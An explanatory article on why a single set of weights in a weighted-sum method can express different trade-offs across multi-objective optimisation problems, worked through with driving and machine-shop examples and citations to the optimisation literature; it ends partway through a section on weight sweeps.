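# Why one set of weights can fail to express a preference across different optimisation problems

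## What weights do when a problem has several objectives

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of choices judged on several measures at once, where improving one usually worsens another. For example, a computer system should answer quickly without using much memory. A common shortcut is to give each measure a numerical weight, multiply each measure by its weight, add the products and pick the option with the lowest total. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) sampled 29 papers on the use of optimisers in software engineering that assumed such weights were available, and 25 of them directly optimised a combined score.

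Weights that give a sensible compromise on one problem can give a lopsided one on the next, even when the preference behind them hasn't changed. This matters because weights are attractive as a seemingly reusable record of a preference. Whether the lopsided compromise is a defect of the weights or the intended result depends on what the person who chose them meant, and people mean at least two different things by weights.

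### One drive and two costs

A driver wants to cover 100 km of country road quickly and with little fuel. The driver can choose any steady speed from 50 to 100 km/h. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a drive of *t* minutes uses 3 + (120/*t*)² litres of fuel.

| Speed (km/h) | Time (minutes) | Fuel (litres) | Minutes saved per extra litre, for a small change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.00 | 7.5 |
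| 75 | 80 | 5.25 | 17.8 |
| 72 | 83 | 5.08 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 4.44 | 34.7 |
| 50 | 120 | 4.00 | 60 |

Minutes and litres are the two *objectives*, the quantities to minimise. (Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative.) This road, this car and the speeds the driver can choose make up one *problem instance*, a concrete version of a problem with its own feasible options. The same drive with a trailer is another instance with the same objectives. Each option leads to an outcome, here a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point with minutes on the horizontal axis and litres on the vertical axis.

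One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Driving at 75 km/h with the windows down might take 80 minutes and 6 litres of fuel. Closing the windows cuts the fuel to 5.25 litres without changing the time, so nobody who cares only about time and fuel has a reason to leave them open. Slowing to 60 km/h saves more fuel but takes longer, so neither speed dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome dominates. On the front, no objective can improve without another getting worse. According to Miettinen's *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (1994), Edgeworth set out the idea in 1881 and the economist Vilfredo Pareto developed it in 1896. Miettinen also notes that every point on the front is mathematically as good a solution as every other. To choose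 among them, somebody has to supply information that the objectives do not contain.

A few reference points help describe where a choice lies on the front. An *individual minimum* is the outcome reached when one objective is minimised alone. The driver's two individual minima are 60 minutes with 7 litres and 120 minutes with 4 litres. The *utopia point* combines the best value of each objective over the front. Here it is 60 minutes and 4 litres, which this car cannot achieve. The *nadir point* combines the worst values, 120 minutes and 7 litres. With two objectives, the individual minima give both points. *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2025) explains why the nadir is harder to find with three or more. The worst values among the individual minima may fall short of the true nadir, and no efficient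 general method for finding it is known, so practitioners mostly use those values as an approximation.

### The line that slides

The *weighted sum* turns the pair of objectives into a single score:

score = w₁ × minutes + w₂ × litres

Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. They add up to 1 by convention, though whole numbers are easier to follow. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 20 on litres, a litre counts as much as 20 minutes.

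Outcomes with the same score lie on a straight line. For a score of 200, the line runs through 60 minutes with 7 litres and 120 minutes with 4. A lower score gives a parallel line closer to the bottom left corner of the plot. Minimising the weighted sum therefore means sliding the line towards that corner for as long as it still touches an outcome the car can produce. In this example, the line last touches the front at 83 minutes and 5.1 litres, where the score is about 185.

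On a smooth front, away from its ends, the line and the front have the same slope, −w₁/w₂, at the last point of contact. The last column of the table lists the rate at which the front trades minutes for litres, and the optimum is where that rate matches the 20 minutes per litre in the weights. The weights therefore fix the slope at the optimum but not its location, which depends on how the front curves, and the weights contain no information about that. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp describe the same geometry for any number of objectives. Minimising a weighted sum finds the feasible outcome furthest from a flat plane on its better side, and the weights set only the plane's tilt. They prove that moving the plane without tilting it leaves the answer unchanged.

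If all the weights are positive, the outcome with the lowest weighted score is always on the Pareto front. Any outcome that dominated it would be no worse on any objective and better on at least one, so it would have an even lower score, which is impossible. This argument fails if a weight is zero. For example, if fuel has zero weight, an hour's drive with the windows down scores the same as an hour's drive with them up, so the method could choose the one that uses more fuel.

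The converse, that every point on the front is optimal under some choice of weights, needs an extra condition. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state it as convexity of the set containing all attainable outcomes and everything no better than them. This means that for any blend of two attainable outcomes, some attainable outcome must be at least as good on every objective. The drive meets this condition. For example, the midpoint between its two individual minima is 90 minutes and 5.5 litres, and the car can do the drive in 90 minutes on about 4.8 litres. Non-negative weights can reach the whole front when the condition holds, but if it fails because part of the front bulges towards worse outcomes, entire stretches can be unreachable under any weights. De Weer and colleagues say convexity is usually missing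 in their field, the automatic design of structures.

### Units, ranges and normalisation

Whether equal weights favour speed or saving fuel depends on the units. If time is measured in minutes, equal weights make a litre of fuel worth one minute, and the best drive is the fastest one allowed. If time is measured in hours, they make a litre worth an hour, and the best speed drops to 50 km/h, even though the road, the car and the driver are the same.

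The usual remedy is *normalisation*, which means rescaling each objective, most often so that its range on the front runs from 0 to 1:

normalised value = (value − utopia value) / (nadir value − utopia value)

For the drive, this gives (minutes − 60)/60 and (litres − 4)/3. Equal weights on the rescaled objectives lead to 83 minutes and 5.1 litres, whether time is measured in minutes or hours. This is the same outcome as before, because a range of 60 minutes against a range of 3 litres gives an exchange rate of 20 minutes per litre. The subtraction doesn't affect which option is chosen, since it takes the same amount off every score. Only the division matters, and dividing an objective by its range is the same as dividing its weight by that range. Normalisation therefore still applies an exchange rate between minutes and litres, but the ranges of the instance determine it.

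Miettinen describes another way to normalise objectives, which is to divide each one by its ideal value instead of its range. Chen and Li compared four normalisation methods on 38 software systems and projects. They found that the choice of method could change the results significantly and that no method was best in every case.

### Two readings of "50–50"

Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, use the usual description of a weight as an objective's "relative importance". According to the MATLAB manual *Optimization Toolbox*, however, the weighting coefficients need not correspond directly to relative importance. Both can be right, because "importance" is too vague to specify what a weight is for. Chen and Li give the example of someone who calls a system's response time three times more important than its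 memory use, which becomes weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This could compare a millisecond of response time with a megabyte of memory, or the whole range of response times with the whole range of memory use.

On the *exchange-rate reading*, weights specify how much of one objective is worth giving up for a unit of another. Fifty–fifty means that a unit of each is worth the same, so the units must be named first. A driver who would accept 20 extra minutes to save a litre of fuel has stated a complete preference, without needing to know the road or the car. Where the drive falls between the fastest and the most fuel-efficient then depends on that preference, the road and the car, and the driver has expressed no wish about it.

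On the *position reading*, weights specify where the solution should lie between the individual minima. Fifty-fifty means the middle, favouring neither objective. Many people would understand the phrase this way in conversation, and it requires no exchange rate in minutes per litre. It does require the ends of the front, so it cannot be applied until the instance is known.

Miettinen treats weights both as exchange rates and as a way to steer towards a solution, within about a page. She writes that if a decision maker supplies the weights, their ratios are marginal rates of substitution, which are exchange rates between small amounts of two goods. She then says that the objectives should be rescaled to similar magnitudes, because one can steer the method towards solutions that are desirable in proportion to the ranges only after rescaling. She also cites the view that weights should express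 willingness to trade, not relative importance. Rescaling makes sense for someone who wants a certain position within the ranges, but if someone with a firm exchange rate in mind rescales the objectives without converting the weights to match, the weights no longer express that rate.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp define the position reading exactly. They work on automatic controllers, which must solve a new optimisation problem at every step and cannot ask a human each time. They argue against using a preference directly as a set of weights, because the weighted sum doesn't account for the objectives' ranges, which may change over time in a controller. Instead, they measure distances along the normalised front and treat the individual minima as anchors, each pulling on the solution with the strength the preference assigns to it. With two objectives and a 50–50 preference, the solution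 lies halfway along the front. For the drive, that is about 82.5 minutes, less than a minute from the normalised weighted sum's solution.

Such close agreement is partly luck. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp tested several methods on two artificial problems with three objectives each, scoring how near the solutions came to their expected positions, with 100 per cent for a perfect match. On a smooth, regular front, the weighted sum with range scaling scored 94 per cent. On a front cut from the same shape by three extra constraints, it scored 64 per cent, and most preferences ended up on the front's outer edge. Their two new methods, which aim a search at the front from points based on the individual minima, scored 94 and 91 per cent on this second front. This is a fair case against using the weighted sum to choose a position on the front, but not against using it to set a rate of exchange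 between objectives, because the test did not measure whether the solutions honoured such a rate.

On this drive, a driver who wants 20 minutes per litre and a driver who wants the middle agree because the ranges happen to be 60 minutes and 3 litres. A change in either range can make them disagree.

### Preference indefiniteness

*Preference indefiniteness* is a convenient name for what happens when one set of weights fails to pick out, across instances, the trade-off that a stated preference calls for. The preference has to be stated because otherwise nobody can tell a failure from a correct answer that looks odd.

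Its most visible form is a trade-off that changes between instances. If a car is towing a trailer, going faster takes more extra fuel, so a driver who keeps to a fixed rate of 20 minutes per litre should slow down. Someone who wanted the middle of the range between fast and slow now finds the drive well towards the slow end and concludes that the weights have stopped working. But the result is correct for anyone who wanted to trade at 20 minutes per litre, and they could complain only if the speed had stayed the same.

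Different weights can also give the same solution. Every driver who values a litre at less than seven and a half minutes will drive at 100 km/h, because the front ends there. The lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* point out that when the number of options is finite, a solution on the front often belongs to a whole region of weights. This does the driver no harm, but it makes the driver's preference hard to infer from the speed, since 100 km/h fits a rate of seven minutes per litre and a rate of one minute equally well.

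Conversely, one set of weights can leave several solutions tied. If the car could manage only its two end speeds, both would score 200 at 20 minutes per litre, and the choice between them would depend on the software. Every point also ties on a straight stretch of front that has the same tilt as the line, but Miettinen notes that standard routines for linear problems usually return only the corner points. If the weights are read as exchange rates, a tie means the driver is indifferent and either answer will do, but a driver who wanted the middle would be told to take one end or the other.

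## The same weights when the range of one objective changes

Towing a trailer changes the driver's front in several ways at once, so the effect of range is easier to see on a front that only stretches along one axis. For such a front, a few lines of algebra give the effect for every choice of weights.

### An ordinary job and a large one

A workshop cuts parts from expensive metal. Careful cutting wastes less metal but ties up the machine for longer. Let *t* be the level of care, from 0 for the fastest cut to 1 for the most careful, and suppose that

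f₁ = *a*(1 − *t*)² and f₂ = *bt*²

where f₁ is scrap in kilograms and f₂ is extra machine time in hours. The fastest cut wastes *a* kilograms and takes no extra time, while the most careful one wastes nothing and takes *b* extra hours. So *a* and *b* are the ranges of the two objectives. More care always means less scrap and more time, which puts every level of care on the Pareto front.

The weighted sum is w₁*a*(1 − *t*)² + w₂*bt*². Its slope with respect to *t* is −2w₁*a*(1 − *t*) + 2w₂*bt*. Setting the slope to zero gives

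*t* = w₁*a* / (w₁*a* + w₂*b*)

With positive weights the score curves upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum.

On an ordinary job, *a* and *b* are both 1. Equal weights, which here make an hour worth a kilogram, give *t* = 0.5, with 0.25 kg of scrap and 0.25 extra hours. On a large job, careless cutting wastes up to 4 kg, but the most careful cut still adds an hour. The same weights then give *t* = 0.8, with 0.16 kg of scrap and 0.64 extra hours.

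The large job has four times as much metal at stake, but the workshop wastes less metal than before. If it kept *t* at 0.5, a little more care would take 0.01 hours and save about 0.04 kg. With one kilogram weighted the same as one hour, more care is worthwhile until *t* reaches 0.8. On a job with 100 kg at stake, the same weights would leave only 0.01 kg of scrap and use almost the whole extra hour.

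The weights still work as an exchange rate, because at both solutions the last bit of machine time saves metal at one kilogram per hour. But if they were meant to select a solution in the middle, they have instead produced one with scrap at 4 per cent of its range and time at 64 per cent.

Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that almost every set of positive weights selects at most one outcome in a given problem, even if the front has hollows or gaps. With two objectives, the weight ratios that select more than one outcome form at most a countable set, so one could list them one after another. For most weights, then, any ambiguity must come from moving between the two jobs, not from either job alone.

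### A change of unit and a change of range

A change of unit could also produce the range of 4. If the workshop starts recording scrap in units of 250 grams, the ordinary job has a range of 4, and equal weights again give *t* = 0.8. As with minutes and hours on the drive, leaving the weights unchanged is a mistake on either reading, and dividing the weight on scrap by four corrects it.

OpenMDAO's *Multiobjective optimization*, a documentation page for engineering-optimisation software, describes a similar problem in aircraft design. Structural weight in kilograms might be around 5,000 and a drag coefficient around 0.1, so an optimiser that adds them will concentrate on structural weight. Strictly, each objective's influence depends on how much it varies between the available designs, not on its size. If every design weighed exactly 5,000 kg, the choice would depend only on drag.

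The algebra is the same whether the unit shrinks or the job grows, so a formula that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, and someone has to know which one applies. Normalising to remove the effect of units also removes real differences in how much is at stake.

### Normalising each job separately

If the workshop divides scrap by *a* and time by *b* before applying the weights, both ranges drop out of the formula:

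*t* = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Equal weights now give *t* = 0.5 on every job. The ordinary job is unchanged, and the large job comes out at 1 kg and 0.25 hours, a quarter of the range on each objective. This fixes the problem for a workshop that wanted the middle.

The drawback is that the workshop trades machine time for metal at a different rate on each job. Dividing the large job's scrap by 4 has the same effect as using weights of 0.2 for scrap and 0.8 for machine time on the original numbers. At the chosen point on that job, the workshop turns down a little extra machine time that would save metal at 4 kg per hour, although on the ordinary job it accepts anything better than 1 kg per hour.

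Much of the engineering literature treats range normalisation as routine. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, call it the most robust way to transform objectives. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) applies the position reading by dividing each of the user's weights by the range of its objective, so that the solution will be consistent with the weights the user assigned.

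The result also depends on where the range comes from. For the simpler method of dividing by a maximum, Marler and Arora allow either the worst value among the individual minima or the absolute maximum over all options. The absolute maximum can come from an option that nobody would pick. Suppose a badly set machine could waste 4 kg on the ordinary job without saving any time. Every sensible setting is better, yet dividing by this new maximum moves the equal-weights solution from 0.25 kg and 0.25 hours to 0.64 kg and 0.04 hours. Marler and Arora also allow an approximate maximum based on engineering judgement. If the workshop uses one such figure for every job, it has only changed units, and the exchange rate stays fixed.

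Even for someone who wants the weights to specify a position on the front, normalisation doesn't always achieve this. The workshop's formula is unusually convenient because *t* equals w₁ when the weights add up to 1, so each weight has its own point and evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced levels of care. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tried 99 evenly spaced weights on another smooth, bowed front, with both objectives already scaled from 0 to 1. The solutions bunched up at the ends because the front's slope, according to his formula, runs only from 8/3 to 1/3, and 51 of the 99 weights correspond to rates outside those limits.

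*Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) gives a more extreme case from real metal cutting, where the aims were a smooth surface and fast removal of material. After range normalisation, every weight on smoothness from 0 to 0.8 led to the same settings, so weighting the two aims equally had the same result as ignoring smoothness. Those settings gave a roughness of 0.80 micrometres and a removal rate of about 35,000 cubic millimetres per minute.

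### Adding up the jobs

The best defence of fixed weights appears when the workshop does both jobs and pays for all the metal and machine time itself.

| Weights on scrap and time | Ordinary job (kg, hours) | Large job (kg, hours) | Total (kg, hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50, normalised for each job | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.25 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| 0.30 and 0.70, fixed | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.54, 0.40 | 1.03, 0.49 |
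| 0.50 and 0.50, fixed | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.89 |

Fixed weights of 0.30 and 0.70 beat the normalised choices on both totals. If the workshop uses the full 0.50 hours, fixed weights of about 0.31 and 0.69 cut scrap by almost a fifth, to 1.01 kg. This is an improvement regardless of how much metal is worth compared with machine time.

The saving is possible because the two jobs exchange time for scrap at different rates. Starting from the normalised choices, the workshop can take 0.01 hours from the ordinary job, which adds about 0.01 kg of scrap there, and spend them on the large job, which removes about 0.04 kg. Total time is unchanged and total scrap falls by about 0.03 kg. A swap like this is available whenever the rates differ on two smooth fronts, at points away from their ends. It stops reducing total scrap only when the rates are equal, and applying the same weights to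 both jobs makes them equal.

No alternative can beat positive fixed weights in this way, whatever the shape of the fronts. The chosen outcome on each job has the lowest score available, so changing the choice on either job or both cannot lower the sum of the two scores. That sum equals the weighted sum of the totals, so fixed weights minimise the weighted sum of the totals too. Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal result, so the choices are Pareto-optimal for the two jobs taken as a single problem. Marler and Arora trace this guarantee to Zadeh's work of 1963.

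The guarantee covers every positive pair of weights, so it can't be used to choose between them. Equal fixed weights give totals of 0.41 kg and 0.89 hours, which are just as unbeatable as 1.03 kg and 0.49 hours but useless to a workshop with half an hour to spare. The guarantee also doesn't imply that equal fixed weights beat equal normalised weights on both totals. In the table, they save a great deal of metal but use more time. The argument only rules out varying the exchange rate from job to job when the totals are all that matter.

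It relies on the outcomes adding up and on the workshop's choice for one job not affecting its options for the other. Kilograms and hours do add up over a week. But if each job had its own deadline, finishing one early wouldn't make up for a half-hour overrun on the other, and total hours would no longer measure what the workshop cared about.

The argument also fails, for the same reason, when the jobs belong to different people. Suppose each customer pays for their own metal and machine time, and both consider an hour worth one kilogram of metal. Moving from the normalised choices to the fixed weights of 0.30 and 0.70 raises the first customer's combined cost from 0.50 to 0.58 and lowers the second's from 1.25 to 0.94. The totals improve, but each customer bears only their own cost, so the first has no reason to agree unless the second pays compensation.

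Normalisation can still be wrong for separate customers, because the right weights depend on what each customer wants, and the range of the job doesn't determine that. If both customers value an hour at 1 kg, equal fixed weights serve each of them best, at costs of 0.50 and 0.80. If the second customer values an hour at 4 kg, the normalised choice is exactly right for that customer.

### When the exchange rate itself should move

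So far the workshop has either used a fixed exchange rate between scrap and hours or wanted a solution in the middle. Many preferences fit neither case. For example, the first few grams of scrap may hardly matter while the last kilogram is a serious nuisance, and the same can be true of hours.

Marler and Arora argue in their 2004 survey that a weighted sum can accurately imitate a person's preferences only if the weights are functions of the objectives rather than constants. They add that even a satisfactory choice of weights made in advance doesn't guarantee an acceptable solution, and the user may have to solve the problem again with new weights.

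Suppose the workshop owner's dislike of an outcome is f₁² + f₂², so that each kilogram and each hour adds more dislike than the one before. On the ordinary job, the owner's best outcome is 0.25 kg and 0.25 hours, and equal weights find it. On the large job, the best outcome is about 0.32 kg and 0.51 hours, which requires weights of roughly 0.39 and 0.61. The owner's preference has not changed, but fixed equal weights now give 0.16 kg and 0.64 hours, and normalised ones give 1 kg and 0.25 hours. Constant weights therefore fail here, and the failure does not depend on the owner wanting the middle of the front.

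If the owner's dislike applies to the totals of both jobs instead, a single pair of weights, about 0.43 and 0.57, works for both again. But that pair depends on which jobs came in that week, so the owner couldn't have written it down beforehand.

Marler and Arora (2010), in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, studied what determines the point that a given set of weights selects. They examined how weights relate to preferences, the Pareto front and the values of the objectives, and they identified fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state a preference in advance. In the workshop's case, one formula combines the ratio of the weights, the ratio of the ranges and the curve of the front, which gives the formula its form. The person stating the preference controls only the ratio of the weights. That person may have a typical range in mind, and whether they adjust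 the weights when it changes is an empirical question.

### Scaling by how common a value is

A range depends only on two extreme values. Hönel and Löwe (2022), in *An Approach to Ordering Objectives and Pareto Efficient Solutions*, propose using the whole distribution of attainable values. They draw many decisions uniformly at random from all those available to the decision maker and record the outcomes. The score of a value is the share of draws that gave a worse value. A score of 0.9 on scrap would mean that 90 per cent of random decisions wasted more metal. The method avoids the awkward search for a nadir point, and they report that about a thousand draws are enough in practice.

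Hönel and Löwe tested their scale on the Viennet function, a standard artificial problem with two decision variables and three objectives. The second objective runs from about 15 to about 90. On a range scale, an improvement from 60 to 50 counts the same as one from 30 to 20. On Hönel and Löwe's scale, the improvement from 60 to 50 counts for 0.037 and the one from 30 to 20 for 0.269, about seven times as much, because far more random decisions give values between 20 and 30 than between 50 and 60. They call it a fallacy to expect the two improvements to be equally good.

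Whether it is a fallacy depends on what the numbers measure. If the objective were litres of fuel, ten litres would be worth the same at either end of the scale, however many bad designs burned between 50 and 60. The scores measure only how an outcome compares with the alternatives, not what it is worth to anyone.

Hönel and Löwe also measured how far the trade-off a user obtained was from the one requested, with both expressed in scores. The median error was 0.557 with weights on the raw objectives, and 0.291 when scores replaced the objectives during optimisation. A small neural network, trained on 2,500 solved cases to convert a requested trade-off into the weights most likely to produce it, reduced the error to 0.129. These are large gains for the position reading, with positions measured in ranks. But the raw objectives have enormously different ranges (the third spans only about 0.3),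 so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement ordinary range scaling would have achieved. Some of the original error was also unavoidable because many requests were impossible. For instance, no efficient solution scored below about 0.68 on the second objective. For requests that some efficient solution could meet, the relation between request and result was almost linear.

In the workshop, scores cancel the stretch just as ranges do. Multiplying every scrap figure by 4 doesn't change their order, so asking for equal scores gives the same level of care on both jobs, and the exchange rate shifts fourfold as before. If the draws are even in *t*, the scrap score is *t* and the time score is 1 − *t*. These add up to 1, so an equally weighted sum of scores is the same at every level of care. Asking for equal scores gives *t* = 0.5, but only because of how the dial is marked. If the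 dial showed the square root of *t* instead, even draws along it would put the equal-score solution at *t* = 0.25.

A related approach converts values to z-scores, which measure each value's distance from the average in standard deviations. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) starts from the principle that only differences between preference scores are meaningful and argues that a weighted average of z-scores is the only admissible way to combine them. This would avoid an arbitrary choice of scale, but the standard deviation depends on which options are included, and those can change.

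Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026), in *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, encountered this difficulty within a single run. Their algorithm improves a pool of candidate solutions over many generations and scores each candidate against the current pool, so the same solution can receive a different score in the next generation. To keep the comparison fair, they put the best feasible solution found so far back into the pool before every round of scoring.

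## The same weights on fronts with a corner, a straight stretch or a hollow

Two jobs with the same ranges can still have fronts of very different shapes, and the same weights then select very different trade-offs. To isolate the effect of shape, suppose every job in the workshop ranges from 0 to 10 kg of scrap and from 0 to 10 extra hours. Normalisation would divide both objectives by 10 for every job, which changes no decision.

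### One middle setting in four places

The machine has three settings for these jobs. Setting A wastes no metal but takes 10 extra hours. Setting C takes no extra time but wastes 10 kg. Setting B lies between them, and its waste and extra time depend on the part.

With a weight of *w* on scrap and 1 − *w* on time, A scores 10(1 − *w*) and C scores 10*w*. If B wastes *b* kilograms and takes *b* hours, it scores *b* at every weight, because *wb* + (1 − *w*)*b* = *b*. B therefore has the lowest score when *w* lies between *b*/10 and 1 − *b*/10. It ties with C at the first limit and with A at the second.

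| Outcome of B (kg, hours) | Weights on scrap that select B | Choice at w = 0.45 | Choice at w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | B | B |
| 4.9, 4.9 | 0.49 to 0.51 | C | A |
| 5, 5 | only 0.5, where A, B and C all tie | C | A |
| 6, 6 | none | C | A |

When B is at 2 kg and 2 hours, it forms a sharp corner in the front. A workshop that values a kilogram of metal at half an hour then makes the same choice as one that values it at two hours. Such a corner is a *knee*, a sharp bend in the front where a small gain in one objective requires a large loss in the other. Here, saving the last 2 kg would take 8 more hours. Some methods deliberately look for a knee, including one for controlling a building's energy use. But a choice at a knee gives little information about the preference behind it, which makes it harder to infer drivers' weights from their routes.

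When B is at 6 kg and 6 hours, no weight selects a point between A and C, so the choice jumps from C to A as w rises past 0.5. At 0.499 the choice is C, with 10 kg of scrap and no extra time, and at 0.501 it is A, with no scrap and 10 extra hours.

The scores barely differ across the jump. At 0.499, C scores 4.99 and A scores 5.01. Like the tie between the car's two end speeds, the jump hardly matters on the exchange-rate reading but is about the worst possible result on the position reading.

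A change in the job can cause the same kind of jump while the weights stay fixed. At w = 0.55, the workshop uses B when B results in 4.4 kg and 4.4 hours. If B worsens slightly to 4.6 kg and 4.6 hours, the workshop switches to A, and the extra time rises from 4.4 hours to 10.

### What a hollow hides

A *supported point* is a point on the front that minimises the weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. B is supported at 2, 4.9 and 5, though at 5 it needs exactly equal weights and only ties for the minimum. At 6 it is unsupported but still on the Pareto front, because A takes more time and C wastes more metal, so neither dominates it.

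A workshop might reasonably prefer B, at 6 kg and 6 hours, but no fixed exchange rate between kilograms and hours can express that preference. Preferring B to A means giving up 6 kg of metal to save 4 hours, so a kilogram must be worth less than 40 minutes. Preferring B to C means spending 6 hours to save 4 kg, so a kilogram must be worth more than an hour and a half. These requirements conflict only because the rate is constant. The owner whose dislike of an outcome was f₁² + f₂² gives B a score of 72 and the other settings 100 each, and so prefers B without inconsistency.

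Klemenc and Scagliotti discuss a family of scores, including this one, that raise each objective's distance from its best value to some power before applying the weights. With equal weights and a power of 2, B wins as long as *b* is below about 7.1. Higher powers can select options deeper in the hollow. In the limit, the score is simply the larger of the two weighted distances, known as the *Chebyshev* score, and with equal weights B then wins whenever it is on the front. Capping one objective and minimising the other can also select B. With a cap of 7 extra hours, B wastes the least metal. De Weer and colleagues point out that a cap set too tight leaves no feasible option.

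Whether missing B is a loss depends on whether the workshop cares about each job or only about the totals across jobs. Suppose it has two identical jobs, and B gives 6 kg of scrap and 6 hours of delay on each. Using B twice gives 12 kg and 12 hours. Using A once and C once gives 10 kg and 10 hours, which is better on both. Given enough similar jobs, a mixture of other options beats any unsupported point in the same way, so a workshop that cares only about totals has no reason to use one. A single job doesn't allow a mixture, and if the two jobs belong to different customers, the mixture gives one customer all the scrap and the other all the delay.

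Hollows are common where a problem involves a choice between different kinds of solution. De Weer and colleagues show this with a small truss, a framework of bars that should be both light and stiff. They compared layouts with two, four and eight bars. For each layout alone, choosing the bar thicknesses is a convex problem. But the bars have a minimum thickness, so a layout can't get any lighter once all its bars reach that limit. Lighter designs then need a different layout, and the switch leaves a break in the combined front. When the researchers also let the joints move, the breaks closed, but the front still changed slope abruptly at each change of layout. Without the minimum thickness, the eight-bar truss would have been the best throughout.

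### How far a small change moves the solution

On a smooth front with no hollows, the effect of a small change of weight depends on how sharply the front bends. Write the front as f₂ = g(f₁), so that g gives the machine time needed for each amount of scrap. As on the drive, the weights fix the front's slope at the optimum, away from its ends:

g′(f₁) = −w / (1 − w)

As w changes, f₁ has to change with it to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives g″(f₁) × df₁/dw on the left and −1/(1 − w)² on the right, so

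df₁/dw = −1 / ((1 − w)² g″(f₁))

The second derivative g″ measures how quickly the slope changes along the front. Where it is large, the slope changes a lot over a short distance, so quite different weights give nearly the same solution. Where it is small, the solution has to move far along the front before the slope matches the new weights.

Two jobs can have the same ranges but differently shaped fronts. The first is a large version of the workshop's ordinary job, with *a* and *b* both 10. Its front is clearly bowed, and equal weights give 2.5 kg and 2.5 hours, where g″ is 0.4. The second has a nearly straight front, f₂ = 10.5 − 1.2f₁ + 0.02f₁². Equal weights give 5 kg and 5 hours, and g″ is 0.04 everywhere. Raising w from 0.50 to 0.51 cuts scrap by about 0.1 kg on the first job and about 1 kg on the second. Every solution between the two ends of the second front comes from a weight between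 0.444 and 0.545.

Small changes in the problem have a similar effect. Suppose the next batch is slightly harder to cut, so that saving a kilogram takes 0.04 hours more than before. With equal weights, scrap rises by about 0.04/g″, which is 0.1 kg on the bowed job and 1 kg on the nearly straight one. A kilogram is a tenth of the range, so someone who wanted a fixed position would notice. But if a kilogram is worth an hour, the workshop would lose only the equivalent of just over a minute (about 0.02 hours) by keeping the old setting. The solution on a nearly straight front is sensitive largely because the alternatives are almost equally good.

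The formula also helps explain the other shapes. At a corner the slope changes abruptly, so a range of weights gives the same solution. On a straight stretch g″ is zero and the formula no longer applies. The solution stays at one end of the stretch until w reaches the value at which every point on the stretch has the same score, then jumps to the other end. In a hollow g″ is negative, and the slope condition finds a maximum of the score instead of a minimum. Frommann uses a hollow front given by c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁², where c₁ and c₂ are the two objectives scaled from 0 to 1. At equal weights, the slope condition holds at c₁ = 0.5, where the score is 0.5625. This is the worst score on the front, and both ends score 0.5.

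### Ties are rare on one job and hard to avoid across many

Klemenc and Scagliotti proved that almost every positive set of weights selects at most one outcome. The exceptions take up no share of the possible weights, just as a few points take up no length on a line. This might suggest that ties and jumps are too rare to matter. Even when the weights select a single outcome, several machine settings may be equally good, provided that they give the same scrap and time.

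With two objectives, the exceptions are at most countable because raising the weight on scrap never leads to more scrap. If two different outcomes tie at some weight, their amounts of scrap differ, and no other weight selects an outcome with an amount strictly between them. Each weight with a tie therefore has its own interval of scrap, and a line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals. There can still be many such weights, and they can lie arbitrarily close together.

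People don't necessarily avoid the exceptional weights. Klemenc and Scagliotti give the example of a straight front on which the two objectives always add up to 1. Every point ties at a weight of 0.5, and every other weight selects one of the ends. A weight of 0.5 is a negligible part of the possible range, but it is the one people are most likely to try. Range normalisation makes this problem worse because it turns every straight front into this one, so all the points tie under equal normalised weights. Equal weights also can't separate the options when a job has only two efficient ones, because normalisation turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 0).

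Near-ties are more common than exact ties because they occur across a range of weights. At w = 0.501 with B at 6 and 6, A beats C by 4.99 to 5.01. A solver that stops when it is within half a per cent of the best score could return either. Klemenc and Scagliotti also prove that, for almost every set of weights, ever better approximations converge on a single outcome, as long as the score can't fall without limit. Their proof doesn't establish how accurate the workshop's solver must be to get close to that outcome, and near a tie it must be very accurate.

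The larger difficulty for a reusable set of weights is that the workshop applies the same weights to different problems, while the theorem is about varying the weights on one fixed problem. At w = 0.55, B ties with A when *b* is 4.5. If B's outcome drifts from 4.4 to 4.6, it passes through the tie. Separate jobs may never land exactly on it, but some can fall just below and others just above, which is enough to give similar jobs very different outcomes. Changing the weight moves the tie but doesn't remove it, because every weight has one, at a *b* of 10w or 10(1 − w), whichever is smaller.

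### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

Since the shape of the front is usually unknown, engineers often solve the problem for many weights and let someone choose from the results. Juhani Koski's 1985 article *Defectiveness of Weighting Method in Multicriterion Optimization of Structures* warned that this practice can miss parts of the front in structural design. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explained these omissions geometrically. It also examined how evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced outcomes, even on a front without hollows.

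Frommann's sweep of 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, shows both problems with exact numbers. He sampled each front at 10,001 points and recorded the one with the lowest score, so a poor solver could not be to blame. His bowed front is

c₂ = (4/3) × (1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4)

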